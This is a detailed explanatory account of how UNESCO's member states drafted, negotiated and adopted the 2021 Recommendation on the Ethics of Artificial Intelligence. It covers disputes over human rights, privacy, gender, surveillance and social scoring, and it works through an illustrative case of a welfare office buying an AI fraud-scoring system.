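# How UNESCO's member states negotiated and adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021

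## Where the draft came from and what a UNESCO recommendation is, 2018 to March 2021

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a global standard for how governments should guide the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. All 193 joined the consensus, meaning that no state formally objected and no vote was needed, though governments may still have disliked some clauses. The text grew out of a study that UNESCO requested in August 2018, and much of its structure dates from the spring and summer of 2020, when 24 independent experts drafted it online. Governments began negotiating the wording only in April 2021.

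### What a recommendation commits a state to

UNESCO was founded in November 1945, and its stated purpose is to contribute to peace and security through collaboration in education, science and culture. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, makes the main decisions. It meets every two years, and each state has one vote. An Executive Board of 58 states prepares the conference's agenda. A Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director-General, does the daily work.

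Article IV(4) of UNESCO's Constitution distinguishes two kinds of text that the General Conference can put to its members. A convention is a treaty and needs a two-thirds majority, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority of the states present and voting. The consensus of 2021 therefore went well beyond what the rules required. States do not ratify a recommendation. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper by UNESCO staff for the experts, cites the definition in the organisation's rules of procedure, under which the General Conference "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to apply them by law or other means, each according to its constitutional practice.

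Applying the norms is therefore voluntary, but two procedural duties are mandatory, at least as the Constitution is worded. Each state "shall" submit a recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the close of the session that adopted it, which for the AI text meant by late November 2022. Under Article VIII, each state "shall" also report on what it has done about the recommendation, at times that the General Conference sets. The working paper's wording was softer, with states "invited" to report, generally every four years. In principle, a government could meet both duties by passing the text to the right ministry and reporting every four years that it had made no changes.

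UNESCO's staff nonetheless expected the reports to help identify good practice, gaps and new risks as the technology developed. They also expected the norms to influence national laws, which is the usual hope for such an instrument.

### From a commission's study to a mandate

The process began in August 2018 with a request from the Director-General to the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). COMEST is a standing advisory body of independent experts that UNESCO set up in 1998, and it had published a report on the ethics of robotics in 2017. A working group that included three outside experts completed a preliminary study on AI in February 2019. Speaking for COMEST at a 2019 session, the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek said the group had started from the idea that AI is "a technology of the mind" that affects how people think, understand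 the world and choose, according to a transcript published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). That gave UNESCO, which works on education, science, culture and communication, a reason to write the rules itself. The study covered each of those four fields, as well as peace, gender equality, the environment and the position of Africa.

The Executive Board discussed the study that spring. Its members observed that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all applications of AI. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019) also records their concerns. They did not want to duplicate the work of other UN bodies and asked for a report on what those bodies were doing. They wanted a "clearly intergovernmental" process, with participation from African and other developing countries and enough in-person meetings of government experts in Paris.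 Because of the pandemic, both the drafting and the later negotiations took place online instead.

According to UNESCO, a recommendation was preferable to a treaty because it would be more flexible and better suited to the complexity of the ethical questions, and the reports COMEST had surveyed agreed that a non-binding global instrument was urgent and desirable. The paper does not estimate whether states would have accepted anything stronger.

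In November 2019 the General Conference agreed that it was "timely and relevant" to prepare an international instrument on the ethics of AI "in the form of a recommendation". UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official account of the later negotiations, quotes this wording from the decision, 40 C/Resolution 37. The Director-General was to submit a draft to the next session, in 2021, and to arrange enough consultations between governments before then. In a meeting report from the UN Chief Executives Board (2020), which coordinates the UN's agencies, the chair of a UN committee described the mandate as one for a "multi-stakeholder, multicultural, multidisciplinary and pluralist" process.

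### The Expert Group and the summer of 2020

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, balanced across UNESCO's world regions, to write the text as the Ad Hoc Expert Group. In a Japan-funded working paper, UNESCO staff told the group that it could decide the content and structure, and that member states would settle the final version. The staff also suggested three "foundational values" as a starting point: human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. They argued for the third by saying that other AI ethics documents gave the environment little attention, although the main AI methods used ever more data and therefore more energy.

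The group had a complete text within about six weeks. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May, kept the staff's three values and added human dignity, living in harmony, and trustworthiness.

UNESCO then opened this version to comment from June to August. By its own count, it received more than 800 online responses. Regional meetings drew more than 500 participants, and public workshops about 500 more. Together they produced over 50,000 comments, very roughly 28 per response or participant, which suggests that many people went through the text line by line. IFACCA (2020), a federation of arts councils that relayed UNESCO's news of the consultation, listed experts from 155 countries among those consulted, along with Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Stanford University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These participation figures do not show whose comments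 changed the text.

One set of comments on the May version is available in full, the UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020). In it, the UN's agencies praised the draft as a "solid foundation" but asked for many changes. They wanted a shorter list of values, a narrower scope so that states' actions would be easier to monitor, and guidance on what to do when principles conflict, for instance when a larger dataset would reduce bias but invade privacy. They found the division of the principles into two groups unclear. They also wanted explicit references to human rights treaties, a more prominent place for ethical impact assessment, and fewer policy actions. UNESCO was itself involved in preparing these comments. The Board names it as leader of the drafting group, and Gabriela Ramos, who had taken charge of UNESCO's social and human sciences sector that year,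 moderated the meeting behind them.

The experts' revision of 7 September 2020 made many of the changes the UN had asked for. It reduced the values to four and put the principles in a single series. A new paragraph acknowledged "inevitable trade-offs" between principles and suggested using human rights law, social dialogue and impact assessment to address them. The preamble now cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and the convention against racial discrimination, none of which had been in the May preamble. These changes matched the UN's requests, but the experts had also received 50,000 other comments, so it is impossible to say whether the UN's input caused them. The experts did not give way on the number of policy actions, and the policy chapters alone ran to some 80 paragraphs.

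### How the first draft worked

The September text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has three layers, each meant to make the one above it more concrete. The top layer consists of four values: human dignity and human rights; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and living in harmony and peace. The experts described values as "motivating ideals". The next layer has ten principles, which are closer to rules and cover matters such as proportionality, privacy, human oversight and transparency. Trustworthiness had been a value in the May text, but in September it became the expected result of following the principles.

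The policy areas come next, where the experts set out what governments should do. The September text has ten, although the usual count is eleven, which is the figure the rapporteur gives for the draft that governments negotiated in 2021. The ten are impact assessment, governance, data, development cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. In the first, the experts asked states to introduce an Ethical Impact Assessment, a structured check of a system's likely effects on people, rights and the environment. UNESCO was to develop a method for these assessments and another for judging how ready a country was to apply the Recommendation.

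The experts did not define AI. The staff had advised them in April that an authoritative definition was not their task and might even be counterproductive, since decades of research had produced no agreement on one. The experts themselves reasoned that any definition would have to change with the technology. They instead described AI systems as able to process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Their examples included machine learning and robotics, but also scheduling, search and optimisation, so the software a hospital uses to plan its shifts would probably count. The text applies to the whole life cycle of a system, from research and financing to disassembly. Such an open description can stay in use as the technology changes, but it also leaves each government a good deal of room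 to decide which of its systems the text covers, and the UN agencies' worry about monitoring applies here too.

### Ethics, law and the objection from human rights

The most debatable idea in the September draft is in its opening paragraph, where the experts called ethics "a dynamic basis for the normative evaluation and guidance of AI technologies" and said societies could use it to accept or reject a technology. They declined to equate ethics with law, human rights, or a "normative add-on to technologies".

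They gave two reasons for this. First, technology moves faster than legislation, and ethical principles can guide conduct where the law is unclear or does not yet exist. Second, as the staff had argued in the working paper, a system can be safe, secure, lawful and profitable and still damage people's autonomy, dignity or mental health, so technical feasibility alone does not justify building it.

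Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that works on internet policy, took the process seriously because it expected many states to turn to non-binding texts for guidance, with no global treaty on AI in prospect, and because UNESCO, unlike the Council of Europe or the European Union, is a global body. It was therefore disappointed that the draft was framed around ethics. In *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published on 30 April, it argued that human rights law already deals with most of the harms at issue, such as discrimination and intrusions on privacy, and that UN principles on business and human rights already set out companies' responsibilities. It warned that a separate ethical framework would imply that the law is inadequate, and that governments wanting to escape their obligations could then point to a softer standard with UNESCO's name on it.

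Global Partners Digital also objected that the draft did not fully define "ethics", "quality of life" or "just" societies, so each state could interpret them as it liked. The draft kept a sentence from the September text that required a final human decision only in matters of life and death. The organisation wanted humans to decide wherever an AI system seriously affects someone's rights, as in criminal sentencing.

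The drafting history gives the objection some support. In the May 2020 preamble, the experts wrote of applying existing international law responsibly "if this application is in line with ethical frameworks", which comes close to putting ethics above the law. By September they had removed that condition. They named human rights law alongside ethical standards as a basis for harmonising national rules, required the values and principles to comply with that law, and ended with a clause that nobody may read the text as approval for acts contrary to human rights. Global Partners Digital itself accepted that the 2021 draft was clear on compliance and better than the previous summer's version.

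The remaining disagreement was partly about which issues mattered. Some of the draft's subjects lie at the edge of human rights law or beyond it, such as children's attachment to companion robots, the effect of voice assistants on endangered languages, and the habit of talking about machines as if they were people. The experts saw these subjects as reasons for having an ethics of AI at all. Global Partners Digital counted guidance on human-robot interaction among the "more peripheral issues" and feared that governments would lose sight of impact assessment and human oversight among around 100 detailed recommendations in no order of priority. Its argument on that last point is the stronger one, since a ministry with a small staff cannot act on 100 recommendations at once. It is harder to argue that ethics as such weakens the law when the draft gives human rights law precedence, though delegates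 would return to the relation between the two in the negotiations.

### The member states' comments

UNESCO sent the first draft to its member states in September 2020 and asked for written comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight states and two observers replied, and some proposed new wording. Only about a quarter of the member states replied, though they adopted the final text by consensus in 2021.

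The Secretariat, not the Expert Group, then worked the comments into the text in January and February 2021. UNESCO's rapporteur describes the March 2021 draft as an "ambitious yet policy-friendly blueprint" and reports that it kept the four values and ten principles. UN agencies had asked the previous summer for fewer policy actions, but the draft that went to the government negotiators had eleven policy areas, one more than the experts had written.

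## The negotiations of April to June 2021

The Special Committee, made up of technical and legal experts whom governments had named to negotiate the text, opened online on 26 April 2021. It had two five-day sessions, in April and June, to agree on a preamble and 141 paragraphs. By 30 April delegates had reached about paragraph 25 and had left five of those paragraphs in brackets, the usual mark for wording still in dispute. At that pace the committee would have needed more than 23 further days to finish, but it had only the five days in June.

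Delegates spent some of their time on a bracketed paragraph, arguing over whether AI systems are technological or "socio-technological". In June they settled the matter by deleting the adjective and writing only "AI systems", which also kept the scope as broad as possible.

### How the committee got through the text

Adam Al Mulla, Kuwait's delegate to UNESCO, chaired the committee. According to SAMENA Daily's *Kuwait chairs UNSCO meeting on ethics of artificial intelligence*, he had already said publicly that the experts would endorse a final draft in June, for adoption in November. This made the timetable hard to extend, so during the April session he proposed four criteria for the amendments that delegates would discuss, and all the member states accepted them. An amendment had to be highly important to the country proposing it, concern the substance of the text, and preserve the effectiveness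 of a non-binding instrument. It also had to avoid points of style, matters that the text might address elsewhere, and issues that delegates had already debated.

The ban on repeating old debates probably did the most to make agreement possible. When a committee works by consensus, one delegation can hold up a paragraph indefinitely. Many paragraphs are also settled by trades, in which one government drops its amendment because another has dropped its own. If either could reopen the paragraph a week later, neither would have much reason to drop its amendment.

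Most of the bargaining took place in the intersessional consultations, working meetings between the two sessions that could propose wording but not approve it. On 17 May governments received the April amendments that met the criteria. They then submitted others that they thought qualified, and had a consolidated text by 31 May. Over three weeks they met on 12 days, for more than 40 hours, and dealt with over 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134. Some paragraphs took many hours, but delegates often withdrew an amendment once they saw that nobody supported it.

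Around 300 people took part in the formal sessions, representing 102 of the 193 member states (53%) and 49 observers, including the United States, which was not a member at the time. Most of the detailed work on the text that all member states later adopted took place in the consultations, which drew 130 experts from 70 countries (36% of the membership). UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, writes that the same participants attended both, and that this helped the June session approve most paragraphs one by one as the consultations had left them. By her figures, the overlap can only have been partial, since at least 32 of the member states in the formal sessions sent nobody to the consultations.

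The June session was still long. *UNESCO recommendations on Ethics of AI* (Luís, 2021), a participant's note to a Portuguese AI mailing list, describes six hours a day on Zoom. Only the full committee could take decisions, so Al Mulla let states reopen a paragraph on request, but only to bring back amendments they had already submitted. He applied this rule to Iran, which had missed the deadline for adding a reference to the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN document on the information society, and to Russia, which arrived with new amendments on impact assessment. Each got a sentence in the rapporteur's report instead. This required no concessions from the other delegations, and it probably helped the objectors show their governments that they had not simply given in.

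Those sentences are the main public evidence of which governments wanted what, but they cover governments unevenly. Geingos links only seven to particular disputes (Iran, Japan, Morocco, Poland, Russia, Singapore and the United Kingdom), in most cases because they asked her to note their position. She refers to the others only as "some" or "many" member states. Iran and Russia come up most often because they lost arguments and wanted this on record; they did not necessarily propose the most changes. Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, describes a wider conflict, with intense bargaining over every detail and numerous controversies among the member states.

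### Ethics and human rights law

Some delegations shared Global Partners Digital's worry about a separate ethical standard. They feared that readers would take the preamble to mean that human rights were no longer adequate and that ethics should replace them. Many others replied that the proposed amendments completely changed the meaning of the paragraph. The chair of the Expert Group's bureau explained that the experts did not intend to replace law. The critics still insisted on a clear hierarchy in which human rights law was the most important source and ethics provided guidance while technology changed quickly.

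The states that wanted changes to the experts' text got most of them. In September 2020 the experts had written that ethical values "can powerfully shape" policy and legal norms. In UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the committee approved on 25 June, those values "can help develop and implement" such norms. The approved text also omits the experts' point about gaps in the law and their refusal to equate ethics with law or human rights. Its closing paragraph now rules out any reading of the text as "replacing, altering or otherwise prejudicing" states' obligations or rights under international law.

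States also argued over the hope that ethical standards would help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms" across the world. Some pointed out that nobody had an international mandate to harmonise such norms, and that varied national rules might be useful because countries could learn from them. The committee settled on "developing AI-related norms", with ethical standards "in full respect of international law". Russia reserved its position even on this wording. It considered any talk of harmonising or developing norms premature until states had adopted international ethical standards, which the committee was then drafting.

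By August, Global Partners Digital was fairly satisfied. It found the final text more clearly grounded in human rights law, with ethics mostly supplementing that law rather than replacing it. It still objected to undefined terms such as "quality of life". Delegates had bracketed the paragraph on quality of life in April because they disagreed over how it dealt with harm to people and communities, but they approved it in its original form in June.

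### Privacy, information and accountability

Several governments objected to calling anything a right unless it appeared in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. After long discussion, delegates kept privacy as a right but removed the word "right" from passages on access to information and on being told about algorithmic processing. In the September 2020 draft, people had "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was making a decision, whereas in the approved text they "should be fully informed". Other passages changed in a similar way between September 2020 and June 2021. A right to have one's personal data erased became an ability to erase it, and a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine became something states should ensure.

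The approved text gives the people affected somewhat more protection in practice on two points, though a weaker basis for claiming it. Its wording on algorithmic decisions also covers decisions that AI only informs. Users who find that they are talking to a machine should be able to refuse and ask for a human, which the September draft did not offer.

The United Kingdom and Singapore accepted privacy as a right but asked Geingos to record that they would have preferred the Universal Declaration's wording, under which nobody may suffer "arbitrary interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. That wording is narrower than a general duty to respect and promote privacy, because it leaves room for interference that a government can justify. The difference may not be large, because another paragraph already permits limits on human rights if they are lawful, reasonable, necessary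 and proportionate.

Singapore raised a more practical objection to the sentence on transparency under which serious threats to human rights may require "the sharing of code or datasets". Most delegations wanted to keep it. Singapore observed that the sentence does not specify who should receive the material, and that such a general requirement could infringe privacy and intellectual property and compromise cybersecurity. Singapore had a point, since the approved sentence does not distinguish between giving the material to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality and posting it on a public website.

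Iran thought that states, as well as people, should be told when an algorithm makes a decision, because governments are responsible for national security and stability. The committee did not add this, but it accepted Iran's reference to AI systems with "extra-territorial impact" in the same paragraph. It had earlier refused to attach a similar phrase to the private sector's human rights duties, because most delegations thought this would exempt companies without cross-border effects.

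The later text included protection for whistle-blowers, which the September draft did not. Delegates decided to keep it because some countries might treat whistle-blowers as a threat. Russia and Iran replied that the provision would be meaningless in their countries because their laws had no such category, though that gap in the law is arguably a reason to include the provision.

Member states did not change the experts' wording on legal personality, under which responsibility must always lie with people or existing legal entities and AI systems should not become legal persons. Japan did not block this wording, but it commented that there was no international consensus on the question and that states should not rule out a discussion that might become relevant later.

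### Custom, gender and the grounds of discrimination

In September the experts had asked states to ensure that AI developers and users complied with human rights law while showing "awareness and respect" for cultural diversity, including local customs and religious traditions. The sentence did not say which should prevail when a custom conflicted with a right. By June it also included the clause "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Iran and Russia wanted to delete the reference to precedence. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and religious traditions, so it was not simply defending tradition against rights. The other delegations regarded the sentence as a delicate compromise and refused to change either part.

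The United Kingdom asked what the paragraph on human interconnectedness was based on. The rapporteur traces it to Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person because of other people. In the experts' version, the whole to which everyone belongs is "diminished when others are diminished", while in the approved version it "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive".

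Delegates spent much of the consultations on gender. They kept the emphasis on women and girls, partly because gender equality is one of UNESCO's two global priorities. In June, Russia reopened the paragraph on "gender diversity" in AI research and proposed either replacing the term with "gender equality" or adding boys and men. It argued that not all countries recognise gender diversity as a concept. The other delegations kept the original wording, and Russia had its concern recorded. The measures in that paragraph are mostly incentives for girls and women to enter the field and action against stereotyping and harassment, so the dispute was more about wording than policy.

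The removal of "sexual orientation and gender identity" was a bigger change, but there is less argument about it on the record. The experts' first draft for UNESCO included the phrase in its list of grounds for non-discrimination, which appeared in the paragraphs on dignity, inclusion and fairness. The approved text does not use it anywhere. The new list adds race, colour and descent, and ends with "any other grounds". The approved text also drops sexual life from its examples of sensitive personal data, and a passage on violence against women and "all other types of gender identities" now refers to "under-represented groups".

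It is not known who asked for this change. A working group drew up a list of grounds in April, but the full committee did not adopt it until June, after further discussion in the consultations. Geingos does not mention sexual orientation in her account, so the phrase could have been removed at any point between September 2020 and June 2021, including when the Secretariat revised the text in January and February. The open ending is not much of a concession in return, since the September list already ended with "other status". Each government can decide whether "any other grounds" covers gay people, including governments that prosecute them.

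Russia took the more inclusive side in a smaller dispute over teaching materials on AI ethics. The committee wanted these in "local languages, including indigenous languages", and thought "local" already covered minority languages. Russia feared that speakers of minority languages would not get the materials unless the text named those languages.

### Weapons, sanctions and development

In September, the experts had listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues. The approved text replaces this with "security and policing, dual use", where dual use means technology with both civilian and military applications. The new phrase is broader because it covers policing, but it does not make clear that the concern was weapons. This change was also made between September 2020 and June 2021, with no public indication of who wanted it. The approved text still addresses military concerns to some extent.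 It adds the aim of encouraging the peaceful use of AI, and a sentence against ceding life and death decisions to AI systems "as a rule", which seems to apply to weapons as much as to hospitals.

A few states asked for more references to peace, security and stability, but the committee judged that the text already had enough. It was firmer in resisting any mention of "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions that a state or group of states imposes without UN authority. Most delegations held that sanctions were a matter of international law and security, outside UNESCO's mandate. In June, Iran again proposed mentioning them, in four places, and received a little support. It instead got the words "including through multilateralism" in a preamble sentence on global cooperation, and a note of its view that sanctions hold back AI in the countries under them. That view is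 plausible, since sanctions can cut a country's researchers off from hardware and foreign partners, but the added phrase does not address the problem.

Iran had more success on development. It and other countries argued that the right to development was a recognised human right that AI would directly affect. The preamble gained two references to development and also cites the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. Iran's repeated requests to name the UN Charter mostly failed because the majority thought "international law" already included it, but one paragraph mentions the Charter and the preamble has a separate line on it.

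The approved text omits the experts' most ambitious proposal on cooperation. In September they had wanted member states to "develop and implement an international legal framework" to encourage cooperation, with special attention to poorer countries.

Delegates also cut long lists of other organisations' work because the lists were hard to complete and would soon be out of date. They moved the preamble's references to AI principles from bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to an annex of the rapporteur's report. Iran wanted these references deleted entirely because it believed there was no consensus on the principles' content. It also tried and failed to remove UNESCO's own Internet Universality Indicators, a set of measures for national internet policy, from the preamble.

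### Supervision and the word "voluntary"

Russia's broadest objection was to UNESCO's role after adoption. It wanted UNESCO to offer the Ethical Impact Assessment and the readiness assessment only "upon request", and it wanted the name of the first written in lower case. It also thought the monitoring section was premature and focused too much on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Many states disagreed, and Gabriela Ramos, speaking for the Secretariat, defended the tools as part of the organisation's mandate. They also pointed out that the phrase "interested Member States" had already been added during the consultations, so UNESCO would work only with governments that wanted its help.

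In September 2020 the experts had proposed that UNESCO publish "a comparative index" of national policies on AI ethics. By June 2021 the text no longer included the index, and the remaining methods were meant to help a country examine itself. The index was the only tool that could have embarrassed a government that did not follow the Recommendation, because journalists and opposition parties could have used it to compare their country with its neighbours.

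Russia also asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" in the clause that recommends the text to member states. Several delegations thought this was obvious, but the committee agreed to add them. The phrase changed very little legally, because applying a recommendation was already voluntary. It did affect how people described the result. Global Partners Digital noted that many states had stressed the text's voluntary character during the talks, and *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), a report by the news agency IPS, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks in its first sentence.

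Other delegations used the text's non-binding status to resist further weakening. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to defer to domestic legislation. A large majority answered that a non-binding text respected national law anyway, and Russia settled for a note of its concern. Poland and Morocco raised a legal objection to the clause that Russia had amended. The committee had replaced "constitutions" with "constitutional practice", the term in UNESCO's rules, because some countries have no single written constitution. Poland and Morocco argued that the terms mean different things and that the text could have kept both.

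The last discussion was about the role of business. In September the experts had asked states to "ensure assumption of responsibilities by all stakeholders", including private companies. Under the approved clause, states should engage stakeholders, "including business enterprises", so that they "play their respective roles". Delegates who wanted firm language argued that the preceding clause already contained "on a voluntary basis" and that the text should not become much weaker. Russia stated in a final reservation that it might have difficulty implementing certain parts, but it did not block the draft, and the committee approved the whole text on Friday 25 June.

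## What the approved text says, including on mass surveillance, social scoring and the environment

The draft that the Special Committee approved on 25 June 2021 became the Recommendation almost word for word. The published edition, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the draft's paragraph numbers and the experts' three layers of values, principles and policy areas.

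The approved text keeps three of the experts' four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, and diversity and inclusiveness. The fourth changed from living in harmony and peace to living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The ten principles are proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness and literacy; and governance that includes many stakeholders and adapts as the technology changes.

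Most of the actions the Recommendation sets out for governments are in its eleven policy areas. Communication and information is the only one of these that had no chapter of its own in the September 2020 draft.

| Policy area | One of its requests to governments |
|---|---|
| Ethical impact assessment | Set a procedure for public authorities to assess AI systems |
| Governance and stewardship | Investigate harm caused by AI and provide redress |
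| Data policy | Let people see and erase their personal data, with some exceptions |
| Development and international cooperation | Contribute money, data and expertise, especially for poorer countries |
| Environment and ecosystems | Assess and reduce the environmental impact of AI |
| Gender | Reserve public funds for gender-responsive schemes |
| Culture | Assess how AI affects the owners of works used to train it |
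| Education and research | Develop AI ethics curricula for all levels |
| Communication and information | Give users reasons when platforms remove content, and a way to appeal |
| Economy and labour | Retrain workers at risk and prevent abuse of market dominance |
| Health and social well-being | Leave final decisions on diagnosis and treatment to humans |

None of these requests has a deadline or a numerical target. Some of them will conflict, as open data and privacy often do. The experts had written of "inevitable trade-offs", but member states softened this to "there may be tensions". Under the approved text, governments should manage these tensions case by case.

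### A welfare office buys an AI system

To see how the layers fit together, suppose a city's welfare office wants to buy software that estimates how likely each benefit claim is to be fraudulent and recommends refusing the riskiest ones.

Under paragraph 57, before a public authority signs a contract, it should openly assess whether AI is appropriate for the task, then which method would suit it, and then whether using it would violate the state's human rights obligations. If it would, the authority should "prohibit its use". UNESCO's first draft, written by experts, included the same three questions but no prohibition. The experts did want authorities to "be required to" make the assessment, but member states settled on "should".

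Paragraph 26 sets out the tests for the decision. The method has to be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, its use must not violate human rights, and it should suit the context and have "rigorous scientific foundations". Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the argument would mostly be about the other tests. For example, if the supplier trained its model on past investigations, the model may mostly predict which people the office used to suspect. Unless the office could rule this out, it would struggle to show that the method has rigorous scientific foundations. The experts had applied these tests only to the choice of a method. Member states extended them to "the choice to use AI systems", so the office would also have to explain why it needs AI when it could hire more caseworkers.

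Paragraphs 50 to 53 cover the Ethical Impact Assessment, which should identify effects on human rights, particularly those of marginalised people, as well as on labour rights and the environment. Citizens should be able to take part. States should also be able to assess how AI affects poverty, which is clearly relevant to a benefits system. Where a system may put human rights at risk, developers and users should test it broadly before it goes on the market, "including in real-world conditions if needed". This is sensible for most products but awkward for a benefits system, because the test would involve real claimants.

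The procedure should include external review. This is an important safeguard because the office conducting the self-assessment also wants the software. In September 2020 the experts wanted public authorities' assessments to be open to the public without qualification, but UNESCO's approved text says they should be open only "where appropriate". A welfare office could easily use that wording to withhold its assessment, arguing that publishing the details would help fraudsters.

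Once the system is running, the office should monitor it. Under paragraph 62, outside bodies such as an independent data protection authority should monitor it too. That paragraph lists welfare among the sensitive uses, along with law enforcement, employment and health care.

Paragraph 38 sets out the claimant's protections. The office should tell her that AI informed the decision and give her the reasons if it affects her rights. She should also be able to put her case to a designated member of staff who is "able to review and correct the decision". The experts had offered only the chance to ask for an explanation. For the claimant, the review is probably the most useful addition in the text, because it gives her access to a particular person with the power to change the result. The paragraph doesn't set a time limit for the review or require the office to keep paying her during it. Since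 the Recommendation is voluntary, she can rely on these protections only if her country has put them into law.

### When a human has to decide

The office also needs to know whether the software may refuse a claim on its own. Under paragraph 26, a human should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or "difficult to reverse", or where life and death may be at stake. The experts' draft covered only life and death. Paragraph 36 adds that "as a rule" people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

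In August 2021, Global Partners Digital called the sentence in paragraph 36 an improvement but too weak. It repeated its April demand that humans decide wherever AI seriously affected someone's rights, and extended it to decisions with legal effects. The criticism slightly understates the change, because the organisation did not discuss the wider rule in paragraph 26.

Even so, its test would work better in the welfare case. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so a human would have to decide. Under paragraph 26, the office could argue that a refusal is easy to reverse because it can always pay the arrears later. But the claimant may have lost her flat by then. Someone designing the procedure knows in advance that a refusal has legal effects but not how much damage it will do, so "difficult to reverse" is a poor guide.

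The disadvantage of a test based on legal effects is that an office might have to put a caseworker on thousands of routine approvals, since approving a claim has legal effects too. In its comments on the previous draft that April, Global Partners Digital had accepted that human determination may not always be feasible where the impact is less serious, and asked for oversight and accountability in those cases.

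Member states adopted a stricter rule for medicine, under which humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. They were less strict about the courts, although Global Partners Digital had used criminal sentencing as its example in April. Paragraph 63 refers to safeguards, judicial independence and human oversight, but does not explicitly reserve the final decision for a judge.

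One of the most significant outcomes, according to Global Partners Digital, was UNESCO's task of developing a method for Ethical Impact Assessment. The organisation thought this could lead to a standard assessment for governments and companies, but might also distract from assessments based purely on human rights. Paragraph 52 partly addresses this concern by including states' human rights obligations in the assessment, though how much that helps will depend on how assessors weigh those obligations against other factors.

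### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The last sentence of paragraph 26 attracted most of the press attention: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It is not in the first draft, and UNESCO's rapporteur does not mention it, although she recorded disputes over much smaller matters. No state asked her to note a reservation about it. Global Partners Digital listed it among the changes in the final text, so delegates probably added it between April and June 2021. On 21 April, five days before the committee first met, the European Commission had proposed a law that included a ban on social scoring. The proposal may have given delegates the idea, but there is no direct evidence of this.

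The Recommendation does not define social scoring or mass surveillance. Social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. Mass surveillance usually means watching large numbers of people without suspecting any of them in particular. Many cases are still doubtful under these definitions. A bank's credit score rates behaviour and has serious consequences, and so does a welfare office's fraud score, particularly if the software uses data from outside the benefits system. The word "purposes" is also difficult to apply, because a government that connects a city's cameras to facial recognition software will normally say that its purpose is to catch criminals or find missing children.

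A government could also cite other paragraphs to argue that the Recommendation allows some mass surveillance. The only other reference to surveillance, in paragraph 72, calls for privacy safeguards "including addressing concerns such as surveillance", which sounds more like regulation than prohibition. Paragraph 11 permits proportionate limits on human rights, and paragraph 140 requires the Recommendation to be read as a whole. But the sentence in paragraph 26 has no exceptions, and it would add nothing to that paragraph if mass surveillance were acceptable whenever it passed the ordinary test of proportionality.

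UNESCO's press release, reproduced in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, goes further than the text and states that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" both uses. The sentence does name them explicitly, but "bans" is misleading for a voluntary text, particularly as the drafters chose "should" in a paragraph where they also wrote that the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights". Global Partners Digital comes closer when it writes that the text "calls for their prohibition", though the sentence does not tell governments to legislate. In effect, 193 states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but each state can decide what those terms cover.

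Gabriela Ramos also spoke of a ban when she presented the text to the press. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, she called such technologies "invasive" and said they infringed human rights, but she did not name any country or company that used them. The newspaper itself drew the contrast with China, citing a report by the research firm Comparitech that put 16 of the world's 20 most surveilled cities there. IPS reported that UNESCO's members included states known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials admitted to "difficult conversations" during the talks but did not say what they were about. When journalists raised doubts about a non-binding text, the officials replied that member states realised the world needed the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction.

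### China's support

VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* called China's support significant. Trivium China's *Isn’t it AIronic* (2021), a briefing on Chinese technology policy, observed that English-language media had "scoffed" at China's part in the consensus. Both reactions may attach too much meaning to China's position, which amounted to not objecting. The rapporteur does not mention China, so the official account of the negotiations contains no Chinese argument for or against the sentence.

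The charge of hypocrisy is also weaker on social scoring than on surveillance. Brussee argues in *China's social credit score*, an analysis for the German think tank MERICS, that China's Social Credit System does not give every citizen a score, despite its reputation in the West, and that it is fragmented, hardly digitalised and mainly about businesses. Some cities did experiment with personal scores in the 2010s. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. Official media criticised many of these pilots, and by 2019 the central authorities had declared that scores could not be used to penalise citizens. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and limited it to rewards.

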